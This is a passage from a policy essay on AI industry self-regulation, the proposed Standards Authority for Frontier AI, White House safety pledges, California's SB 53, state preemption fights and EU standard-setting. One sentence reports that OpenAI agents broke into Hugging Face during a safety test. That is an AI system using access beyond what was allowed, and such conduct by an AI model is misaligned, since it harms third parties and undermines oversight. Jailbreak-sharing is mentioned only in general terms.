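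- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons or attack computer systems.

A company loses little by warning its rivals about a jailbreak, because the same jailbreak often works on several models and hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because it alone resists a particular one. Sharing information about capabilities is more sensitive. If a company tells its rivals that an unreleased model can now break into computer systems, it also reveals how far its research has got. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, and the members' lawyers helped define what the agreement covers.

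In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, including "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. A commenter in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how, or whether, members enforce it. The same commenter saw a use for the Forum, since a company's lawyers might let it show rivals safety research that they would never let it publish.

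### What reached outsiders, and what bound the members

The companies have shared some of their expertise. Small developers can use the technical reports to set up their own tests, and officials can use them to judge other people's tests. The Frontier Model Forum has also commented on the federal government's draft guidance about testing AI and preventing its misuse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which wrote some of that guidance, hosts the Forum's slides on handling incidents.

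These documents mostly explain methods. The specific findings, such as which prompts defeat which model, go to the members. This is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But a government agency could keep these findings secret too, and what it learns depends on what a company chooses to tell it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes such briefings as voluntary and shaped by what both sides agree is useful. It also asks for clearer legal protections for companies that share. The slides distinguish this sharing from incident reporting, in which companies notify an authority within a set time after something has gone wrong.

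There is less evidence that the Forum has bound its members. Thomas gives two examples of members lowering their own standards. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. Thomas attributes both changes to competition, since a company that tests for longer releases later and loses customers and investors. This is the free rider problem that Olson described. The Forum makes it easy for members to take steps that require little sacrifice, but it does not reduce what they lose by delaying a release.

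In July 2026, during a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. The break-in did not breach the Frontier Model Forum's rules because the Forum had never agreed to supervise its members' tests, but it did expose that gap.

### How the plan for a standards authority came about

On June 2, OpenAI published a blueprint for a national framework that would, among other things, have written recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed an American organization that would test the most powerful systems before their release. He wanted to model it on FINRA instead of creating a new federal agency. He said the money should "likely mostly come from industry", because the organization would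 need first-rate specialists and a great deal of computing power (The Straits Times 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft failed for lack of support inside the administration. A Chinese account of the same reporting, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed it. Their opposition may have made officials hesitate. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

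So self-regulation was the three companies' second choice, and other technology companies had helped to block their first. The industry was divided, unlike the usual picture of companies resisting regulation together. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so it had reason to dislike anything that might slow them all down, while regulation would have given the leading developers some protection from being undercut by less careful rivals.

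Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already in talks when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for joint testing and auditing on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the plan three days later. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to go ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December, though their target date had not yet passed.

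### What SAFA would do

Most of what is known about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, so the plan may have changed. According to these reports, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

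That last task could matter because a company that has promised "appropriate" testing can claim to have kept its word whatever it did. If a standard specifies the tests, how long testers get with the model and the form of a required report, an outsider can see whether the company complied. But SAFA's standards could also turn out like the Responsible Care audits, certifying that a developer has a testing process without setting out what result should stop a release.

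The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this work. 李 reports that some in the working group doubted CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its resources, but that nobody had decided how the two bodies would divide the work. If CAISI lacks money, an alternative to an industry-run tester is for AI developers to pay it fees, as chemical makers do toward the government's reviews of their products.

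The membership was also undecided. SAFA would decide which models count as "frontier" and so fall under its standards. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be in the first round, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

The names under discussion to lead it suggest that the companies wanted credibility with both parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. The three companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, though some of the others had not heard from them.

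Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid among the possible scientific advisers. Beth Barnes leads METR, a nonprofit that tests developers' models, and she might advise on the rules that decide which testers qualify. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Few people understand these tests well, and most who do have ties to someone with an interest in the results.

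### How far it resembles FINRA

As reported, SAFA covers the same subject as FINRA, rules of conduct for competing firms, but it has little of FINRA's power and no supervisor like the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal law | None |
| Membership | Compulsory | Undecided, with voluntary standards |
| Approval of rules | SEC can reject or reverse them | No government body |
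| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Undecided |
| Inspection | Its own examiners | Third-party testers, perhaps its own as well |
| Sanctions | Fines, repayment, suspension, expulsion | None announced |
| Appeals | Within FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court | None announced |
| Money | $1.3 billion budget from industry fees | Undecided, though Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |
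| Antitrust | Congress set up the system, so rivals can agree on rules | Ordinary antitrust law applies |

The table's most important entry, "voluntary", comes from *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. If a company can ignore a standard or leave, the standard cannot protect the companies that follow it from being undercut.

Thomas thinks direct regulation would struggle because companies hold the relevant knowledge, government pay cannot attract enough people who understand the technology, and the technology changes faster than statutes do. He also thinks lawsuits come too late if the harm is a catastrophe. He therefore wants Congress to require every developer above a certain size to join a single FINRA-style body, recognize the Frontier Model Forum as that body, and create an agency with the final say over its rules and penalties.

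In his example of how it might work, a model scores above a set threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the body's rules, the developer must then submit results from further tests, and if those were poor, it would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If the developer released it anyway, the body could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the body did nothing, the supervising agency could go to court itself.

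Under its published outline, SAFA could produce the threshold and the tests, but nothing reported so far would supply the suspension, the fine or the agency. INPO, the nuclear operators' body, may be the better comparison, since it also has no legal power over its members. But INPO had the backing of a regulator and an insurer, and SAFA's planners would need to find substitutes for both.

Thomas accepts that a dozen rich and politically powerful members would be harder to control than FINRA's 3,000 brokers, and he wants independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers. But an agency could watch a dozen companies closely, whereas Bernard Madoff could hide among thousands.

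### Two pledges without penalties

On September 29, President Trump met AI executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, the president also published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the commitment's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

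Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. Independent auditors would assess the models, and an independent committee of the company's board would review reports on the company's progress.

The promise of authority for safety staff addresses a weakness. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' warnings about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. An independent committee might have heard those warnings if staff had been able to reach it.

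The audits may be narrower than they sound. Auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A model can pass that test and still be dangerous if it does what a malicious user asks.

Nobody announced any means of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, as Duball points out, although it can punish companies for breaking their own promises, such as those in websites' privacy policies. The commission might be able to act against an AI company that advertised its compliance but did not comply, though a pledge to a president is a less obvious case than a promise to customers. Trump also said he might set up a ten-person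 board to police AI safety. The White House had collected voluntary AI commitments before, starting in 2023, and 16 companies signed those with no arrangement for checking compliance.

Zuckerberg and Huang, who had reportedly opposed a body with government backing, signed this pledge for their companies. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the pledge in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

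Others think self-regulation is the wrong starting point. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information, in a remark 李 repeats, that companies and politicians sometimes set up a new organization to answer public worry without solving the problem. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 percent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

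Supporters of industry bodies and supporters of a public regulator disagree less about expertise than they appear to, since a public regulator would still need the companies' knowledge. They differ over who should write the first draft of a rule. Thomas wants a public agency that can overrule the industry. Both sides consider such an agency necessary, but the voluntary bodies and pledges of 2026 don't include one.

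In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other companies made further promises by agreeing to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "a human-centred approach" to AI. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had hosted a meeting two months earlier. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. Having an outside author makes the wording less likely to favor one developer, but it does not give anyone the power to enforce the principles.

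| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planning SAFA | Joint Commitment | Named as a Dumfries House signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No |

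Only the three companies planning SAFA appear in every column. They are also the companies that least need persuading.

### A cartel, or a standard?

On September 13, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect. Smaller developers had already complained in August, after the White House met the big companies about rules for frontier models and did not publish the result (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

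A safety standard can hurt small competitors even if it applies equally to every company. Suppose the required tests cost $10 million for each model. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, and 10 percent for one that earns $100 million. Thomas doubts that this matters much, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so anyone who can build one can afford to test it. He is right about companies at the frontier, but SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models. If it set the threshold low, companies with much smaller budgets would have to run the tests too. If it also required companies to be able to withdraw a faulty model, developers of open models could not comply once people had downloaded their models.

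The reported plan does not yet support Gomez's charge. If Meta and the developers of open models stay out of the first round, the founders will pay for tests and their rivals will not. But those rivals would also have no part in writing standards that might later apply to them. Cohere competes with all three founders, so Gomez has an interest in the argument too.

Whether an agreement violates antitrust law depends largely on what the companies agree to do. Hovenkamp's distinction between a genuine standard and a bare agreement to hold back a technology works fairly well in the simplest cases. If SAFA requires models to pass certain tests, each company can release its model as soon as it passes, and the companies still compete to release first. If the companies agree that nobody will release a more powerful model before a certain date, they have removed that competition, as the carmakers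 allegedly did with smog devices. Safety would be a weak defense, since American courts generally ask how an agreement affects competition, not whether less competition might be good for society.

Antitrust law mattered in September, when Amodei called for a slower pace of development and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. A company that decides on its own to slow down breaks no antitrust rule, even if it says so publicly and hopes others will follow. A joint decision would be much riskier.

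Some proposed AI rules fall between a test and a pause, such as the minimum testing period before release that Thomas suggests. A 60-day minimum would give testers time to find faults, but each company would also know that no rival could release a model faster. A court would probably want to see that the tests needed 60 days, and it would look harder at a period the companies had chosen to suit their release schedules.

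SAFA could also repeat the boiler engineers' mistake in the Hydrolevel case if someone on loan from Google ruled on whether a competitor's model crossed the threshold, or if the founders' staff decided which auditing firms qualified. It could reduce this risk by having outsiders make those decisions and letting an excluded company appeal to people who had no part in the original ruling.

Careful procedures would still not give SAFA the antitrust protection that FINRA's members get from Congress. The companies could point out that the White House told them to settle on standards among themselves, but encouragement from officials is not a statutory exemption. The carmakers made a similar argument about California officials in the smog case, and no court ruled on whether it excused them.

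## AI lobbying on state, federal and European rules

While OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a standards authority, technology trade associations were trying to soften, delay or override governments' proposed AI rules. Five American associations are prominent in these disputes. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) speak mainly for large internet platforms. TechNet is a network of technology executives, and the Chamber of Progress describes itself as center-left. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses.

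Trade associations' members often disagree. OpenAI and Cohere both belong to BSA, although Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel. Anthropic supported a 2025 California bill on frontier AI. The Chamber of Progress opposed it, and CCIA, TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

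Companies that build AI models also have different interests from companies that use them, because regulating risky uses instead of models shifts the burden from a handful of developers to thousands of their customers. BSA said California should regulate high-risk uses. But when another California bill, AB 1018, proposed to regulate automated decisions in areas such as hiring, a coalition of business groups called its main requirements "unworkable, unnecessary, and unjustified" (CalChamber, 2025). CCIA also lobbied on the bill, which did not pass that year.

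### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main bills on frontier AI. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one and carry it out before training | Publish one and follow it, with no minimum standard |
| Safeguards | Reasonable safeguards before release | Describe any safeguards |
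| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | A share of the cost of training the model | $1 million |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should write such rules. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including the removal of a proposed state agency. It then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

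In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. That can't be the whole explanation, because he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bigger difference is that SB 1047 required developers to make their models reasonably safe, while SB 53 requires them to say how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

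Industry pressure may have influenced the veto, but the move toward disclosure also came from the working group Newsom convened afterward. Its California report on frontier AI favored transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 on its recommendations. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, so he also had good reason to write something the governor would sign. Disclosure is still useful because, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out, developers would have to follow their published safety policies, which some companies had seemed to ignore when those policies were voluntary.

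### What the opponents got

The influence of SB 53's opponents is easier to trace in the last weeks before the bill passed, because the Assembly committee listed the changes made that summer and said their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". The committee did not say which opponent had asked for which change, but BSA's August 21 letter (BSA, 2025) shows what one association wanted about two weeks before the final amendments.

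| BSA's objection in August | Text in September |
|---|---|
| The bill regulates models instead of high-risk uses | Unchanged |
| Third-party audits, due from 2030, are premature | Audits removed |
| The definition of a "dangerous capability" is too vague | Narrowed and merged into the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Harmless access to a model's weights counts as an incident | Access counts only if it leads to death or injury |
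| Fifteen days is too short to report an incident | Unchanged |
| Published safety plans could help attackers | Developers must still publish plans but can redact them |

The legislature also made changes that BSA's letter had not requested. It raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Other opponents may have asked for these changes, though legislators might have raised the revenue threshold on their own to spare smaller developers.

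The governor's working group had recommended third-party assessments, and in July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly audits to the bill despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The committee delayed the audits to give the young auditing industry time to grow. BSA replied that the industry might still not be ready by 2030, because auditors had no agreed standard to apply and there was no good way to choose one. BSA was also worried about trade secrets.

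BSA was right that standards were missing, and the planned standards authority is supposed to set qualifications for auditors. But the bill had already allowed more than four years before audits would become mandatory. In September 2026, a year after the legislature dropped the audit requirement, six AI companies promised the White House that they would accept independent audits.

The passage on model weights is the best example in this record of an association telling legislators something useful. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The August bill treated any unauthorized access to them as a critical safety incident. BSA pointed out that an employee who briefly gained access through a clerical error, and changed nothing, would trigger a report to the state. Many such reports could make the serious ones harder to find. People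 who manage access to software would notice this problem more easily than a legislator would.

The September text solved the problem by requiring a report only when the access "results in death or bodily injury". That went much further than BSA's example required, since an exemption for accidental access would have been enough. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident under that clause until somebody was hurt. Nobody has shown that BSA's letter caused the change, but legislators can easily accept a sound technical point and then adopt a broader remedy than it justifies.

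A year later, in August 2026, BSA welcomed amendments to another California bill, SB 813, that removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and safety. It still objected to the rest of the bill, which set up a framework for independent organizations to verify AI systems but did not require developers to use them.

### The campaign to override state laws

BSA wrote in its letter on SB 53 that a single national law would work best. The industry's allies in Congress first tried to block state laws without passing a national one. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, which NetChoice supported. State attorneys general of both parties and many Republican governors objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican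 leaders looked that November for another bill that could carry similar language. That attempt also failed.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened some broadband funding for states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. The order cannot itself cancel a state law, which only Congress, an agency using power that Congress gave it, or a court applying the Constitution can do. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. The Colorado AI law became the test case in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

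The most serious attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws came on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That would cover SB 53 but might leave room for state rules on how employers or landlords use AI. In return, the bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

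The draft resembles the 2016 bargain over chemical regulation, in which the industry accepted a stronger federal regulator and the states gave up some of their power. The 2025 moratorium had offered the public nothing in exchange for limiting state power. Even so, labor unions, consumer advocates and many House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

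The industry has also put money into elections. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed one in August 2025, and Meta set up its own. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) puts the pledges in the tens of millions of dollars. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI regulation. Individual companies can take sides this way, but a trade association that depends on dues from both OpenAI and Anthropic would find it difficult.

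The American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together conservative state legislators and companies, has written a model Right to Compute Act for states. It would let a state restrict the private use of computing only where the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Montana enacted a similar law in 2025 that also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk management plan. Like the copied privacy bills, such a law can limit a state's later legislators even if Congress does nothing.

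### The cost of a patchwork

The argument for preemption is that a developer releases one model for the whole country. If fifty states each define a "frontier model" or an "incident" differently, the developer's lawyers and engineers must satisfy every definition, or the strictest state's rules in effect apply everywhere. This burden, like the cost of required tests, is heaviest for smaller companies. If following each state's law cost a developer $500,000 a year, following fifty would cost $25 million.

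State laws do differ in places. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also covers frontier developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. But a company that meets New York's deadline will normally also meet California's, and it can publish the same safety plan in both states. The $25 million figure is based on fifty laws with nothing in common, whereas states often copy each other, as they did with privacy. SB 53 also lets state officials accept reporting under an equivalent federal rule in place of their own, so Congress could reduce the duplication without blocking state law.

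The stronger reply is that preemption makes more sense once a federal rule exists that is at least as protective as the state rules it replaces. Until then, only state legislatures have binding American rules on frontier AI, and blocking those rules would spare companies a patchwork by leaving no rules at all. The audits in the June draft partly answered this objection. The draft's supporters could also argue that Congress will not pass a strong law unless the industry gets something in return, as was true of chemicals.

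### Who writes Europe's technical standards

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, but much of its effect depends on technical standards that companies help to write. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it does not specify what level is appropriate for software that screens job applicants. In 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in such details.

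Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it has met the matching duty in the Act unless they can show otherwise. A company may comply another way, but then it has to prove that its method is good enough. Most will prefer the standard, so it becomes close to binding, much as the boiler code did in American states.

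JTC 21, a joint committee of the two bodies, drafts the standards. National standards organizations send experts to it, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, examined 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55 percent came from companies or consultancies and about 9 percent from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

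The number of company representatives on a committee doesn't show that they skewed its standard. Manufacturers sat on the committee that wrote the boiler code, and the code worked well. But that committee included insurers, who lost money when a boiler exploded. Few people in JTC 21 represent anyone who bears the loss when an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant. A standard that specifies a company's paperwork but lets the company choose its acceptable error rate would suit most JTC 21 members.

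The committee missed its April 2025 deadline for the standards, partly because the job is difficult. Standards committees work by consensus, and national bodies comment and vote on each draft. Existing international standards mostly help an organization manage risks to itself, whereas the Act protects the health and rights of other people, which few engineering standards had tried to measure. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports that one researcher at a European think tank suggested companies could be slowing the work on purpose, but no other interviewee raised this.

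The companies gained from the delay, whatever its cause. Without standards, they could reasonably complain that they did not know how to comply. The EU then amended the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review in July 2026. The date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Birhane and colleagues accuse the Commission of uncritically adopting the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. Governments were also unprepared. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that 14 of the 27 member states missed the deadline to name a national authority to enforce the Act.

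Companies also lobbied on the Act itself. Google told the Commission that the privacy-protecting techniques the draft law encouraged would make it hard for a company to show that its training data met the law's requirements or to give regulators direct access to that data. The conflict is real, since an inspector cannot easily examine encrypted data, but it also suited Google. Yew and Judge warn that companies can use such techniques to move data outside the reach of the rules. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced.

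### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models and published it in July 2025, before the standards were ready. Developers can follow the Code to show that they meet the Act. About a thousand people and organizations took part in the drafting, and developers also met separately with the drafters in workshops. Birhane and colleagues repeat a criticism by three policy writers that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional.

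The final code concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation of people. Discrimination is not on the list. The developers preferred a shorter list, but the drafters could also have chosen these dangers because the Act reserves its strictest duties for very large-scale risks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. Meta's refusal suggests the companies did not get everything they wanted, though they did not all want the same thing.

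### Three attempts to measure influence

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to study the industry's influence on AI policy more systematically. In January and February 2024, before any of the rules on general-purpose AI were in force, they conducted 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities and advocacy groups, most of them American. Interviewees most often said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda (15 of 17 interviews), advocating directly (13), influencing academic research (10) and controlling information (9).

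A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two European interviewees said that an association's largest members had more control over what it said. Another expert thought the appearance of agreement mattered most: "By far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus". If so, an association is useful to a large company partly because it hides disagreements like the one over SB 53.

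Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. They worried more about weak rules than about rules designed to keep out competitors. Stigler's theory would predict the second kind, but only three interviews covered it. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the results are well-informed opinion from one point in time. They fit what happened to SB 53 the following year, when opponents asked for fewer duties rather than a licensing system that would protect them.

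Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. The most common argument in the articles, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of them.

The results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Members of the research group had collected 25 of them, and 40 percent of those described lobbying. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits, and only 3 percent of those described lobbying. Two people read each article. Before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but the labels required a lot of judgment.

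The study also labels conduct a mechanism of capture without checking whether it changed a rule. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, an executive exaggerating his product is not capture by itself. The study's list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for than as evidence of capture.

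In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues analyzed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests about AI, including comments from companies and associations. They used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited, checked the model's accuracy against 101 comments they had marked by hand, and compared commenters after adjusting for comment length.

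Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any group except private individuals, which suggests that they were not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses and more than three times as many laws and court cases, but they cited research no more often. In the part of the study on self-citation, 7 of the 443 works that associations cited were their own, compared with 117 of 748 for businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms speak from experience while their associations make the case in the legal terms that agencies use.

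The study concludes that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators by controlling information. But comments are only a small part of lobbying. Companies can also brief officials in private, which could not be observed in the study. The study did not measure whether the comments influenced any rule, and many of the requests had not led to one. Counting citations misses unpublished knowledge, too. The most useful point in BSA's letter, about clerical errors and model weights, had no cited source.
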